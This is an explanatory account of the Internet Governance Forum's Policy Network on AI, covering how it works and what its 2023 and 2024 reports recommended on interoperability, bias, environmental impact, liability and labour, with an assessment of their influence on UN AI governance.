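# The Internet Governance Forum's Policy Network on AI: its reports and their influence on UN AI governance

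## What the Policy Network on AI is and how it works

The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence (PNAI) is a volunteer working process of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum where governments, companies, civil society groups and technical experts discuss internet policy without taking binding decisions. Anyone may join the network. It first met in May 2023 and has since published three main reports, which the IGF now calls Policy Briefs. It prepared the 2023 and 2024 reports for the IGF's annual meetings in Kyoto and Riyadh, and the 2025 report is about the network's own role and future. Members also sent comments to the UN while governments there were working out new arrangements for governing AI. How much the network could affect those arrangements depends on its powers and working methods, most of which come from the IGF.

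### The Internet Governance Forum

The IGF grew out of the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN summit on digital development held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. In its closing agreement, the Tunis Agenda, the summit asked the UN Secretary-General to convene "a new forum for multi-stakeholder policy dialogue" and gave the forum twelve tasks. Most involve talking and learning, such as discussing policy, sharing good practice and helping people from developing countries take part. The task closest to policy-making is to identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". Under paragraph 77, the forum has no oversight function, replaces no existing institution, and is a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process", so a government can ignore its recommendations without breaking any rule. Afnic, which runs France's .fr internet addresses, acknowledges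 that the forum has no formal decision-making power but values it as a place where the parties reach informal understandings.

People in this field call the IGF's method "multistakeholder", meaning that governments, business, civil society, the technical community and international organisations all take part together. The usual alternative at the UN is talks among states alone, with everyone else lobbying from outside.

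The first IGF meeting took place in Athens in the autumn of 2006. By late 2025 the forum had held twenty annual meetings, nineteen hosted by governments and one held entirely online, according to the Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence's *PNAI Policy Brief 2025* (2025). Its mandate was temporary, and the UN General Assembly extended it for ten years in 2015. Governments made the forum permanent on 17 December 2025, according to *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* (Rosas, 2025), a report for the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that supports the open internet.

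The Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG), whose members the UN Secretary-General appoints, draws up the programme of the annual meeting and decides which policy networks go ahead. The IGF Secretariat, within the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, does the administrative work. A Leadership Panel, in place since 2022 and also chosen by the Secretary-General, gives strategic advice.

The IGF's annual meeting lasts only a few days, so much of its written work happens between meetings. The IGF calls this intersessional work, and volunteers do most of it online. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2021 Policy Networks Concept* (2021) distinguishes several forms. Best Practice Forums collect existing practice on questions where the debate has matured. Dynamic Coalitions form on their own, pick their own subjects and get no help from the secretariat. Policy networks, which the IGF introduced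 in 2021, look for gaps in policy on a broad subject and propose ways forward, ideally naming who should act. They get secretariat support, including a consultant. The first ones dealt with internet access and the environment. In 2026 the IGF merged its Best Practice Forums into the policy networks, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Words to action* (2026).

### How the network began

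The idea for the Policy Network on AI came from the IGF's 2022 meeting in Addis Ababa. On the last day, 2 December, speakers from the OECD, the African Union, the European Commission, the Council of Europe, Meta and a Latin American digital rights group met for a main session on AI. According to the session's programme, the Internet Governance Forum's *Addressing Advanced Technologies, Including AI* (2022), they were to discuss whether the many organisations writing principles for AI could develop common ones for judging its risks.

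After each annual meeting, the IGF publishes "messages", a summary of points that participants raised. The draft messages from Addis Ababa suggested a policy network on AI to review how the different AI principles were being implemented, "with appropriate tools and metrics". This task was close to an audit, in which the network would find a way to measure whether practice had changed under principles that governments and companies had already endorsed, and report the results.

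The Internet Governance Forum's *Proposal for an IGF 2023-2024 Policy Network* quotes this wording and attributes it to the "draft" messages. The wording does not appear in the AI chapter of the forum's final *Addis Ababa IGF Messages* (2022), or in the AI chapter of the version the forum posted online for comments. The network's later publications, including the 2025 report, nonetheless quote it as coming from the messages. It is probably safest to treat it as a suggestion from one session. The difference in formal standing is small, because even the final messages only summarise what people said.

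The proposal that went to the MAG in February 2023 was broader than the Addis Ababa sentence. It called for the network to become the "institutional home" for global policy research, debate and recommendations on AI. It argued that the vast majority of AI governance frameworks came from the Global North (the richer countries) and were in English or related languages, and it promised to look for frameworks from elsewhere. It also requested financial help for participants from the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries) to attend. Over two years the network was to produce a report, a compilation of ethical principles and good practice, a series of webinars, and finally a set of shared principles with advice on implementing them. These principles and advice were intended to feed into the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states were then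 preparing. The planned outputs did not include a tool for measuring how well anyone followed existing principles.

The MAG approved the network on 28 February 2023, together with three other intersessional projects. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2023 MAG Meeting II* (2023) records the condition that the new network put more emphasis on AI ethics. The secretariat sent invitations on 22 March, and Moreira (2023) forwarded one to a mailing list on internet rights as *Invitation to Join the IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence!*. The network first met on 23 May. The Internet Governance Forum's slides for the meeting, *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Multistakeholder Working Group 1st meeting* (2023), show an agenda that ran from introductions to an open discussion of what the network should cover.

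### One yearly cycle

Near the end of each year, or just after it, members discuss whether to continue and what to work on, then send the MAG a proposal for another year. For the second cycle, they held this discussion in October 2023, within weeks of the Kyoto meeting. The Internet Governance Forum's *Proposal for an IGF 2024 Policy Network* lists the three subjects they chose: making countries' AI rules work together, the environmental footprint of AI, and labour. For the third cycle, members brainstormed in January 2025 and had the MAG's approval in February.

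Competition for places had grown by 2026. The Internet Governance Forum's *IGF MAG Approves Four Policy Networks for 2026* (2026) reports that the MAG approved four networks, including the one on AI, after a review of more than 60 community proposals. The Forum's minutes of an earlier meeting show that the secretariat had grouped the proposals into clusters and recommended a lead proposal in each for MAG members to consider.

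The network's subjects can change after approval. In the work plan for the first year, the Internet Governance Forum (2023) listed some early suggestions: bias in training data, community control of data sets, cross-border issues, gender, and languages with few digital resources. The plan left the outline of the report to the first meeting and an online consultation in June. By July members had formed three drafting teams, including one on the environment, which had not been on the list. In 2024 the network added liability to the three subjects in the proposal and ended up with four sub-groups.

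The sub-groups do the writing. Volunteers sign up through a mailing list, join a sub-group and work on a shared online document that any other member can open and comment on. About once a month, the whole network meets by video to hear about the sub-groups' progress. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence Meeting IV Summary Report* (2023) describes one such meeting, a ninety-minute call on 18 July 2023 with 64 named participants. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet's basic protocols and then chair of the Leadership Panel, urged them to think about how to make their session in Kyoto count. An official from Japan's communications ministry described the work on AI of the G7, a group of large advanced economies. All three sub-groups reported. The one on gender and race was still defining its main concepts, while the one on interoperability had met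 twice and was concentrating on regulation. An OECD analyst then compared frameworks for managing AI risk, and the facilitators told everyone to start drafting.

The network is looser than the IGF's original design. The 2021 concept paper proposed a working group of 15 to 30 experts, convened by the secretariat for their knowledge of the subject, with others attending as observers. The network also has a multistakeholder working group, which the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* describes as balanced by region, gender and type of stakeholder, but membership is open to everyone at any time. Two or three co-facilitators lead the network day to day. In 2023 they were two MAG members, Amrita Choudhury and Audace Niyonkuru. Niyonkuru runs a Rwandan technology company and is still a co-facilitator in 2026.

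The network opens its drafts to comments from the wider IGF community. The 2023 timetable set 10 September for a complete draft, 12 to 19 September for comments and 20 September for the edited text, just one day after comments closed. The plan did not include a vote by governments or anyone else. The volunteers who write the draft keep a recommendation unless commenters persuade them to drop it.

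The secretariat's consultant edits the report. Maikki Sipinen did this for the 2025 report and also sat on the team that coordinated the network's activities that year. Filling the post can affect when work begins. In June 2026 the MAG agreed to launch the network's new cycle, but the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2026 MAG Meeting IV* (2026) gave early August as the start of substantive work, once the secretariat had recruited its consultants.

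The last step in the original design is a session at the annual meeting, where the network presents its report and invited speakers respond. The Kyoto and Riyadh reports followed that order. In 2025 the IGF met in June, in Lillestrøm, Norway, too early for the report to be ready, so the network held the session before finishing the report. It collected opinions through the session, a webinar and an anonymous survey, and discussed four themes from this material at its online meetings. It finished the report in November, after a written consultation in the autumn.

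### Formal limits

The MAG has renewed the network's one-year mandate each time so far, but it is not obliged to. The permanent status that the IGF gained in December 2025 applies to the forum as a whole, not to the network specifically. However, CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* reports that governments asked at the same time for stronger intersessional work and a stronger secretariat, and told the Secretary-General to propose a sustainable way of funding the forum.

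The network also has no money to act on its own advice. A footnote in its 2025 report explains that policy networks have no dedicated budget for implementing actions, and that the network can make the case for resources or permanence by publishing recommendations. If members recommend, say, that governments measure the water use of data centres, they can publish the idea and argue for it at conferences, but someone else has to pay for the meters.

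The reports carry a UN forum's name on the cover, but the UN has not taken a position on their contents, which matters to anyone citing them. The 2025 report opens with a disclaimer that its views "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations Secretariat". The IGF put the same sentence at the head of the Addis Ababa messages, so it looks like standard wording and is probably not a sign of particular unease about AI.

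### What a report could achieve

The IGF's 2021 concept paper describes how a policy network could have effects without binding powers. The secretariat would identify organisations with influence over a subject, invite them to endorse the network's proposals and relay its recommendations to the bodies that make rules. Universities might use the material in their courses. This strategy could produce several different results, and it helps to distinguish three of them because they require different evidence.

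The most direct way for a network to have influence is to bring people into the debate. Under the Tunis Agenda, one of the IGF's tasks is to strengthen participation, particularly from developing countries, and a network can do this even if no official reads its report. Lists of authors and attendees can show who took part, where they came from, and whether they did the writing or mostly listened.

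Whether others have used the network's ideas is harder to establish. A ministry might borrow a definition, or a researcher might build on a case study. Evidence would include citations, distinctive phrases that reappear in later documents, or a user's own account of where an idea came from. Downloads and praise at a conference session are much weaker evidence.

Influence on an official decision is the hardest kind to establish. There has to be some reason to think that a government or a UN body would have decided differently without the network. A resemblance between a recommendation and a later UN text is weak evidence, since dozens of other organisations may have been asking for the same thing, and the network's members may have picked up the idea from the UN's own drafts. The evidence is stronger if the proposal was unusual, if it reached the negotiators before they settled the text, and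 if the wording then changed in the direction the network had asked for. An account from a negotiator who recalled using the network's submission would be stronger still.

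## The 2023 Kyoto report: interoperability, gender and race, and the environment

The network published its first report, *Strengthening multistakeholder approach to global AI governance*, in October 2023, in time for the IGF's annual meeting in Kyoto. The report runs to 46 numbered pages and has chapters on making different countries' AI rules work together, on racial and gender bias, and on the environment. Its stated aim is to start a conversation, not to provide a comprehensive assessment. It still makes 33 recommendations, many of them without specifying who should act.

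### Who writes AI principles

Like the network's founding proposal, the report starts from the claim that most AI governance frameworks come from the Global North. It cites two studies as evidence. In 2019 researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, analysed 84 documents on AI ethics. According to the report, the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan produced most of them, although the writers concede that the sample no longer represented the field by 2023. In 2022 the Latin American digital rights group Derechos Digitales published a study of how governments in the region drew up national AI strategies. It found that public participation was limited, that few women took part, and that governments had not published breakdowns of which groups participated. Two of the report's authors worked for Derechos Digitales, which probably helps explain how the network came across a regional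 study.

As the report describes them, both studies are about who took part. Neither shows that different authors would have written different principles, which is the more important claim. To support that claim, the report argues that poorer countries supply minerals, energy, data and low-paid labour to the AI industry, and that policy debates overlook the priorities arising from these roles when those countries are absent. The report acknowledges that the IGF has the same problem, since many people cannot afford to travel to its meetings, have poor internet connections or do not work in English.

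### What "interoperability" means

Interoperability usually means that different systems can exchange information and work together, as when a phone on one network can call a phone on another. The IGF Policy Network on AI applied the idea to governance and defined it as a framework with three parts:

- the tools, measures and mechanisms that guide AI development
- interactions and connections among stakeholders
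- agreed ways to communicate and cooperate

The drafting group acknowledges that it reached this definition by consensus among its members, not through a systematic survey. It adds in a footnote that countries need not adopt identical rules.

The report's annex reprints a narrower OECD definition, written for privacy law. It defines interoperability as the ability of different legal regimes to work together so that data can cross borders while staying consistently protected. One can test for this by checking whether data can move and whether it is still protected afterwards. The network's definition lists what interoperability consists of, but includes no test of whether two countries have achieved it.

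Most of the chapter surveys existing policies, and it gives more space than usual to countries outside Europe and North America. A Chinese government paper from 2022 called for an international agreement on AI ethics with universal participation. India's government think tank wanted principles that fit national values and were compatible with international standards. A Caribbean roadmap from 2021 proposed an AI appeal court. The drafters found agreement on principles but not on how to regulate. They thought research exchanges and voluntary codes were more feasible than binding law for the technologically stronger Asian countries. They also warned against letting companies dominate the writing or enforcement of rules.

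The idea of interoperable AI governance predates the network. The G7's digital ministers agreed on an action plan for interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI in April 2023, a month before the network first met, and the chapter describes that plan. A call for interoperability in a later UN text is therefore not, by itself, evidence of the network's influence.

### The eight recommendations

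The IGF's original design for policy networks asked them to name, where possible, who should act. The interoperability chapter mostly does not do this.

| Recommendation | Who would carry it out, according to the text |
|---|---|
| Define and agree what needs a global response | Nobody named |
| Encourage investment in governance infrastructure, including research on safer and fairer AI | Research institutions, NGOs and companies would do the research; no funder named |
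| Strengthen legislative cooperation | National regulators |
| Foster regional multistakeholder initiatives and link them globally | Nobody named |
| Strengthen capacity building through workshops, conferences and online courses | Nobody named |
| Reduce regional disparities by adapting proven practices from elsewhere | Nobody named |
| Monitor and evaluate progress towards policy goals | Nobody named |
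| Uphold and strengthen the IGF, including the network itself | Nobody named |

Participants in Addis Ababa had suggested that the network review how well others were implementing AI principles. The recommendation on monitoring comes closest to that task. The network recommended such monitoring but did not propose any indicators or a body to run it.

The recommendation on legislative cooperation is the easiest of the eight to work through, because it names regulators. They should cooperate across borders and avoid unnecessary costs from differing requirements. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applicants in two countries, and each requires a bias audit. The regulators would have to compare their rules, publish a list of the requirements that match, and decide whether to accept an audit done under the other country's rules. In many places, the legislature would have to give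 them the power to accept it. An outsider could look for the published comparison and the agreement, and could ask the company whether it still pays for two audits. The recommendation includes no such steps or measures, and no deadline.

Governments can at least compare their frameworks. The G20's think tank group, T20 Brasil, cites an example in a 2024 policy brief. In October 2023, Singapore and the United States jointly mapped Singapore's AI Verify framework onto the AI risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Both frameworks are voluntary, so neither country had to change a law.

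The same brief gives reasons to doubt that more interoperability is always better. It argues that civil society groups are worried about weak protection of human rights, and that this worry does not come from differences between laws. Harmonised rules could benefit multinational companies and displace rules that suit local conditions. The network's footnote about identical rules partly answers this objection, but the drafters do not say how much difference is acceptable, or whether, for example, two countries would count as interoperable if one banned a practice that the other allowed.

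### Race and gender

The chapter on race and gender argues that bias can enter an AI system at any stage of its lifecycle, from data collection to the use of its output. Most developers come from historically privileged groups, so the people a system might harm are rarely involved in building it. The main example is facial recognition. According to the chapter, software that guesses gender from a face is wrong 35% of the time for Black women and 1% of the time for white men. The chapter also recounts the arrest of Robert Williams, whom facial recognition software had wrongly identified as a thief. The error rates illustrate intersectionality, the idea that race and gender can combine to produce a distinct disadvantage. An auditor who tested race and gender separately could miss how badly the software performs on Black women, so the chapter treats a system as fair only if outcomes are similar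 across combinations of attributes.

A case from Brazil is more mixed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, people applied for emergency aid through a mobile app, and an algorithm approved or refused each application by checking it against government records, without human involvement. The records often missed recent changes in income or family circumstances, so many people in need got nothing. They could not appeal to an official and had to go to court, where little state legal aid was available. According to the chapter, the system nonetheless paid a large part of the population faster than officials could have. The case shows the need for a quick route to human review. None of the chapter's ten recommendations explicitly includes one, although one covers accountability mechanisms in automated decision-making.

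Several of the ten recommendations are more concrete than the interoperability list. They include compulsory human rights assessments for risky applications, regular audits for bias, gender targets with deadlines and budgets in national AI policies, and seats for affected communities on corporate committees and oversight bodies. Another would oblige governments to collect data on racial discrimination in AI, but it does not specify who could impose this duty. The closest thing the chapter offers to a legal basis is the UN convention against racial discrimination, which already commits states to act on discriminatory laws and policies. The chapter notes that many countries fail to collect the relevant data.

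### A "just twin transition"

In the report, a "just twin transition" means a simultaneous shift to a digital and a green economy, with benefits that everyone should share. The report argues that AI could help with conservation and climate adaptation, but that it also uses large amounts of energy and depends on mining that can damage ecosystems and violate human rights. It also argues that rich countries are too optimistic about AI's environmental benefits in poorer countries, many of which lack the data and infrastructure that the applications need.

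In the first case study, researchers applied machine learning to household survey data from southern Malawi to predict who would go short of food, so that aid could reach them. Location and people's own assessment of their welfare were the best predictors. The chapter then warns that precision farming, which uses data to adjust water, fertiliser and planting, could favour large single-crop farms and tie small farmers to unfavourable contracts with technology suppliers.

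For climate disasters, the chapter describes two Indian government apps. India Quake sends earthquake alerts, and Sagar Vani distributes ocean forecasts and warnings of large waves. Earthquakes are not climate disasters, and the chapter gives little detail on what AI does in either app. It cites no source for this case and reports no results, such as how many people acted on a warning. Yet it concludes that its examples had made "a significant impact on climate-related efforts". The Malawi study supports the narrower claim that a model can help predict food shortages, and the Indian case as written adds almost no evidence.

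The chapter makes fifteen recommendations, on subjects including data sharing, finance, education and the position of women. Some are hard to turn into instructions, such as the call to "reform multilateralism to dismantle the status quo". The clearest is to make monitoring and reporting of AI's environmental impact compulsory. The recommendations are addressed to policymakers in the Global South, who could require reports from data centres on their own territory. Most of the industry would be beyond their reach, because it is concentrated in a few developed countries, according to another part of the report.

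### Who wrote the report

The report credits 38 authors. Ten came from non-profit groups and think tanks, nine from universities and research institutes, and five from government bodies, including two development agencies. Another nine worked for intergovernmental organisations: four for the OECD, three for UNESCO, and one each for UN Women and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. One was an independent researcher. Four came from companies, namely the Chinese AI firm SenseTime, the security firm Kaspersky and what appear to be two consultancies. The report lists no authors from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft or Meta.

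Twenty-three authors are listed under places in Latin America and the Caribbean (ten), Asia (four in China, two in India and one in Malaysia) or Africa (six). Thirteen are listed under a European country or Canada, none under the United States, and two OECD officials have no country listed. These figures are approximate because the list seems to mix nationality with place of work. It gives Canada for a researcher at Oxford, and both Ghana and France for an employee of the French development agency. Still, the network had set out to include people from outside the Global North, and they made up a majority of its authors. They also made up three of the five people who led drafting teams, with one each from China, Colombia and South Africa.

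### What the consultation changed

The open consultation contributed much less. On 6 September, before the consultation opened, the facilitators told members that the interoperability chapter was already final, according to the IGF Policy Network on AI's *Meeting VI Summary Report* (2023). The draft went online on 19 September with a deadline of 27 September. The network's *Meeting VII Summary Report* (2023) records a decision to add two days and begin the final edit immediately afterwards.

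Apart from the coordinator's test messages, the IGF Policy Network on AI's *Consultation* (2023) page shows three comments from two people. The only one from outside the drafting teams was a single paragraph by Faheem Soomro, who suggested teaching AI the way schools had introduced computer science and regulating it through consensus among governments. The other two came from Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, who was already one of the report's authors. More comments may have arrived by other routes.

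The final introduction includes most of Venturini's sentence on AI and climate change, but not her reference to mining. She also objected to the statement that the report would "contribute to" the Global Digital Compact, because the UN had stopped taking contributions. The editors changed this to a contribution to "the discussion on the topics of" the Compact. They did not accept her proposals to replace the OECD's definition of AI with UNESCO's, or to say that AI development must be grounded in respect for human rights.

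The eight interoperability recommendations are identical in the draft and the final report. Other passages changed without any visible request in the comments. The draft's section on facial recognition criticised China's biometric tracking of the Uighurs and named Microsoft and Amazon as sellers of faulty systems. The final version refers only to "ethnic minorities", "AI systems" and "big companies", though it still names Facebook and Twitter when discussing online racism. No explanation for these cuts was published. The editors also added three environmental recommendations, mostly about sharing environmental data. In the supposedly final interoperability chapter, they replaced a passage on an OECD privacy study with one presenting the OECD's AI principles as designed to facilitate interoperability. Four OECD employees were among the authors, but it is not clear who wrote the new passage.

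Some errors remained after editing. One recommendation is for access to "Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence climate technologies", apparently because someone pasted the title of a UNESCO document into the sentence. The report also says that the network wants to promote frameworks in "Latinate" languages in one place and "non-latinate" languages in another. Venturini had asked the editors to delete the "Latinate" sentence.

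### Reception in Kyoto and later use

The network presented the report on 11 October in a session about turning its recommendations into action. The Internet Governance Forum's *Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the official account of the session, describes a panel with speakers from Microsoft, Tsinghua University, the Congolese regulator and civil society groups in India and Brazil. The most useful response came from Nobuhisa Nishigata of the Japanese government, which was then leading the Hiroshima Process, the G7's work on generative AI. He suggested that the report could inform that work by adding perspectives from the Global South, particularly on how to implement interoperability in each region. Nishigata had also attended both of the network's September calls.

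The session ended with calls for a global education initiative on AI literacy and for stronger accountability across the AI value chain, including in the Hiroshima Process. Neither call included a task for anyone present, and neither addressed the recommendation on legislative cooperation.

The network had also planned to supply conclusions for the IGF's summary of the meeting. The IGF's draft *Kyoto Messages* (2023), dated 20 October, does not name the network, and its section on AI does not mention interoperability. It does say that AI's applications and impact "transcend national boundaries", in a background sentence nearly identical to one in the report, and it observes that AI policy work concentrates on the Global North. The IGF Secretariat compiled the Messages and administered the network, so it may well have reused the text. The Messages also call for collaboration between AI policy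 bodies and for tracking the implementation of AI policies, both of which the network had also called for. But the secretariat drew on more than 300 sessions, and other participants could easily have made the same points.

The 2024 brief from T20 Brasil provides better evidence of use. It gives the network's three-part definition in a footnote and lists the report among its sources, although its main text treats legal interoperability more narrowly, as the harmonisation of laws. Some of its advice also follows the network's wording closely. It recommends "workshops, conferences, and online courses for stakeholders", supports regional multistakeholder initiatives and refers to regional disparities in "maturity levels". The brief says the G20 should act on this advice, whereas the network did not say who should. The citation and shared phrases make it very likely that the brief drew on the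 report for more than the definition. The brief is advice for governments, so it is evidence that other policy specialists used the network's ideas, but not that any government adopted them.

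## The 2024 Riyadh report: liability, the environment, interoperability and labour

The network published its second report, *The AI Governance We Want* (Friedman Levy, Pajaro Velasquez et al., 2024), in December 2024, shortly before that year's IGF meeting in Riyadh. It has a short overview and four long chapters, on legal liability, the environmental impact of generative AI, interoperability and labour. At more than 100 pages, it is over twice as long as the 2023 report.

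### Who wrote it

Four sub-groups formed in April 2024 and circulated drafts in October. Members discussed the drafts at two online workshops and sent written comments. The groups had about two months to revise, much longer than in 2023, but the liability group, at least, used the time mainly to adjust the tone of its chapter. The October draft of that chapter, the Internet Governance Forum's *Liability for Harms Across the AI Lifecycle* (2024), states that liability frameworks "fill critical gaps", which the final version changes to "can fill".

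The report credits 48 people as drafting leaders or penholders, ten more than in 2023. It lists 35 of them under places in Africa, Asia or Latin America and the Caribbean, up from 23 the year before. Five appear under the United States, which had none in 2023.

Intergovernmental organisations supplied nine authors in 2023 and two in 2024, one from the International Telecommunication Union and one from the UN's economic commission for Latin America and the Caribbean. The OECD, UNESCO and UN Women no longer had any. Kaspersky still had an author, but SenseTime did not. The newcomers from business included a Pakistani bank and ACT, a trade association for app developers.

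No author came from a leading AI developer, a trade union or a court, which is a weakness in a report about what developers should pay for, how judges should decide cases and what unions should do. The sub-groups knew about part of the problem. According to the Internet Governance Forum's *Summary Report* (2024) of a July meeting, the liability group was looking for people with legal expertise, and the labour group wanted to hear from unions.

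### Why liability might work better than audits

Liability in the report means legal and financial responsibility for harm. The chapter covers product liability, where a victim generally has to prove a defect and the resulting harm, and other civil liability, where the victim usually has to prove negligence as well. The group left out criminal liability because its members' countries have very different criminal justice systems.

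The chapter's main argument is that liability can deal with harms that nobody foresaw. An auditor works from a list of known risks, so one who tests a hiring tool for racial bias may not notice that it also leaks applicants' medical records. A court does not need such a list, because it acts after someone has been harmed and sued. A company that cannot predict every claim therefore has a financial reason to look for dangers that regulators have not named.

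As evidence, the report credits liability with encouraging food allergen labels, airbags and better drug warnings. Governments also made many of these safeguards compulsory, so it is hard to tell how much liability achieved alone. The argument also depends on victims being able to win their cases. The report acknowledges that legal experts consider traditional liability rules a poor fit for AI, mainly because AI systems are opaque and many companies contribute to each one.

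### Who pays for a missed diagnosis

The chapter illustrates both problems with a medical diagnostic system that misses a treatable condition because of biases in its training data. It raises the question of who should pay, but does not work through the case.

Suppose a data provider sells a collection of skin images, few of them from patients with dark skin. A developer trains a general model on the images, a software company turns the model into a diagnostic app, and a hospital buys the app. The app misses a dark-skinned patient's cancer, a doctor relies on the result, and the cancer goes untreated.

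Under negligence rules, the patient would have to show that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the missed diagnosis. The hospital could blame the app company, which could blame the model's developer, which could blame the data. The data provider might reply that it never sold the images for diagnosis. Even with access to the model, the patient's experts might be unable to show that the error was caused by the gap in the data rather than, for example, a blurred photograph. Product liability would remove the need to prove negligence, but the patient would still have to find the defect.

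The drafters suggest investigating a "chain of responsibility", a phrase they use for two different ideas. In one passage it means placing heavier duties on the companies at the source, such as the developer of the underlying model. In another they borrow it from Australia's law on heavy vehicles. As they describe that law, each party must ensure that the next one can meet safety and quality standards. In the hospital case, this could mean that:

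- the data provider checks that the model developer can test for gaps in the images
- the model developer checks that the app company can validate the model for medical use
- the app company checks that the hospital has trained its staff and can report errors

The patient's lawyer could then ask for the records and look for a missing check, which is probably easier than explaining a model's mistake. Each company would also have a reason to turn away careless customers. However, each company would be checking only the customers it supplies, and the fault began with the data. Unless the law also required buyers to check their suppliers, the hospital would have no duty to ask where the images came from. The patient might also have to prove that the missing check would have prevented the harm. The group was therefore sensible to recommend only an investigation.

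A court would still have to divide the cost among the companies. The chapter reports three options from the European Parliament's research service: equal shares, lighter treatment for small companies, or protection for parties further down the chain, with dominant suppliers paying more. Brazil's draft AI law would make suppliers and operators of high-risk systems pay in proportion to their part in the damage, without proof of fault. This would help the patient considerably, but someone would have to determine how much each company contributed to the damage.

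### A survey and a task force

The chapter surveys 15 countries and regions and finds that most have barely begun to address AI liability. Many entries describe data protection laws or ethical principles instead of liability rules. Some passages reflect the lack of legal expertise. The entry on Iran suggests that the word "anyone" in the country's civil liability law could cover "any AI machines", which would make the machine itself liable for compensation. The chapter also wrongly lists poor risk management among the offences that carry the EU AI Act's highest fines (up to €35 million or 7% of turnover), which apply only to prohibited practices.

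One of the four recommendations is to write adherence to industry standards, such as those of the engineering body IEEE, into liability rules. One of the authors worked for IEEE. Compliance would help a company show that it had taken care. But a standard, like an audit checklist, is written in advance, so if compliance were a complete defence, a company could follow the standard, cause a harm nobody had foreseen and pay nothing. Liability would then lose its main advantage over audits. The drafters do not specify how far compliance should protect a company.

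The group declines to endorse a specific legal framework, but it calls for a Global AI Liability Task Force to develop harmonised principles and explore an international framework. These positions are compatible, since people can agree that common rules are needed before they agree on what those rules should be. The group argues that countries should harmonise their rules because companies would otherwise choose lenient jurisdictions, and because poorer countries lack the resources to manage complex liability systems alone.

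The report cites treaties on nuclear accidents and air travel as models. In those industries it is usually clear which operator was in charge, but the diagnostic case is difficult because this is unclear. The recommendation does not specify who should convene or fund the task force, or when it should report.

### The environmental cost of generative AI

The environment chapter follows generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, through six stages of production and use.

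| Stage | Main environmental costs described |
|---|---|
| Computer hardware | Mining, toxic waste from chip factories, discarded equipment, and over 200 kg of carbon dioxide to make one high-performance processor |
| Cloud platforms | Electricity and cooling water for data centres |
| Foundation models (large general-purpose models) | Energy to train the models and then run them |
| Model hubs and operations | Energy to store, update and deploy models |
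| Applications, such as chatbots | Energy for real-time use |
| Services, such as consulting | Energy for the computing that these firms rely on |

The Riyadh report criticises policymakers for concentrating on energy efficiency. More efficient chips do not reduce pollution from mining, and growing demand can cancel out the energy they save. Google's emissions, for example, rose 48% between 2019 and 2023 despite its climate pledges.

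The table is more useful for identifying environmental impacts than for judging their size. The chapter gives almost no figures for the last three stages, partly because most developers do not publish the data. Its figure for electronic waste, 62 million tonnes in 2022, covers all electronics. The chapter also presents an estimate from a 2019 study as applying to a model like GPT-3, which did not exist until 2020.

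The chapter's main recommendation is that governments and international organisations create standard metrics covering the whole chain. It suggests measuring carbon, energy, electronic waste, water and mineral use, and social and economic effects. A regulator might, for instance, require companies to report the kilograms of carbon dioxide emitted per inference, meaning each use of a trained model. Companies would also have to agree on what to count. Otherwise, a company that left out the manufacture of its chips would look cleaner than one that included it, even if their emissions were the same.

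International standards already exist for life cycle assessment, which measures a product's environmental impact from raw materials to disposal. One of the chapter's case studies describes such an assessment of an image-generating service. It covered data centres, networks and users' devices as well as training, and put the service's emissions at 360 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

The drafters nevertheless chose value chain analysis, which also examines who gains economically at each stage. They considered it particularly useful for countries with less developed AI industries. By their own comparison, it lacks a universally accepted method and has a limited environmental focus, so it is an awkward basis for standard metrics. They acknowledge that combining the methods would give a fuller picture. They also want the metrics to suit poorer countries' needs without adding regulatory burdens,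 but do not explain how to do this while keeping results comparable.

The other case studies are meant to show the environmental benefits of generative AI, but most describe different technology. A Malaysian and Indonesian project detects forest fires in satellite images, and a Kenyan app identifies crop diseases from photographs. The clearest generative example is in Ghana, where a model writes code to convert readings from different air-quality sensors into one format.

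### Three kinds of interoperability

The interoperability chapter keeps the broad definition from 2023 but separates three kinds, which makes the idea easier to use.

| Kind | What has to work together | Main barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Laws, policies and regulators | Countries classify risks differently, some frameworks are voluntary, and many lack practical detail |
| Technical | Software, hardware and standards | Regions adopt standards unevenly, and poor infrastructure makes some standards hard to meet |
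| Data and privacy | Data formats, privacy rules and sharing arrangements | Some countries have no data protection law, small firms struggle with compliance costs, and governments restrict transfers for security reasons |

The diagnostic app could face all of these barriers. Two countries might put it in different risk categories and demand different paperwork. A hospital's record system might be unable to read its output. Privacy law might prevent the company from using foreign patients' images to fill the gap in its data.

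In 2023, the network had not explained how much countries' rules could differ, and the new chapter partly answers that question. Its drafters argue that railways need a common gauge, but AI regulators can often translate between national requirements. As an example, they cite the mapping between Singapore's and the United States' voluntary frameworks, which the T20 brief had also cited. They think it could work, at least in theory, for China and the United States to use different frameworks for managing risk. They also warn that a search for consensus could weaken protection for human rights.

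The recommendations repeat the 2023 call for regulators to cooperate and avoid unnecessary costs, but add some methods. Countries could recognise each other's certificates or regulatory decisions, test AI systems jointly, and share anonymised data for research. The group also wants a common system of risk categories, which would be harder to achieve because, as the chapter shows, Singapore, China and the United States each classify risks differently.

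As in 2023, the editing was uneven. A passage in the appendix on the Global South includes the sentence "Added 'unique' for emphasis and adjusted the tone for clarity and specificity." It looks like a note from an editor or a writing tool, pasted in by mistake.

### Labour

The labour chapter covers the people who help build AI and the people who work under it. Data workers, increasingly based in the Global South, label images, clean data sets and moderate content. Some have worked long hours in repetitive, insecure jobs. The chapter cites a 2023 *Time* investigation into Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour on a project for OpenAI.

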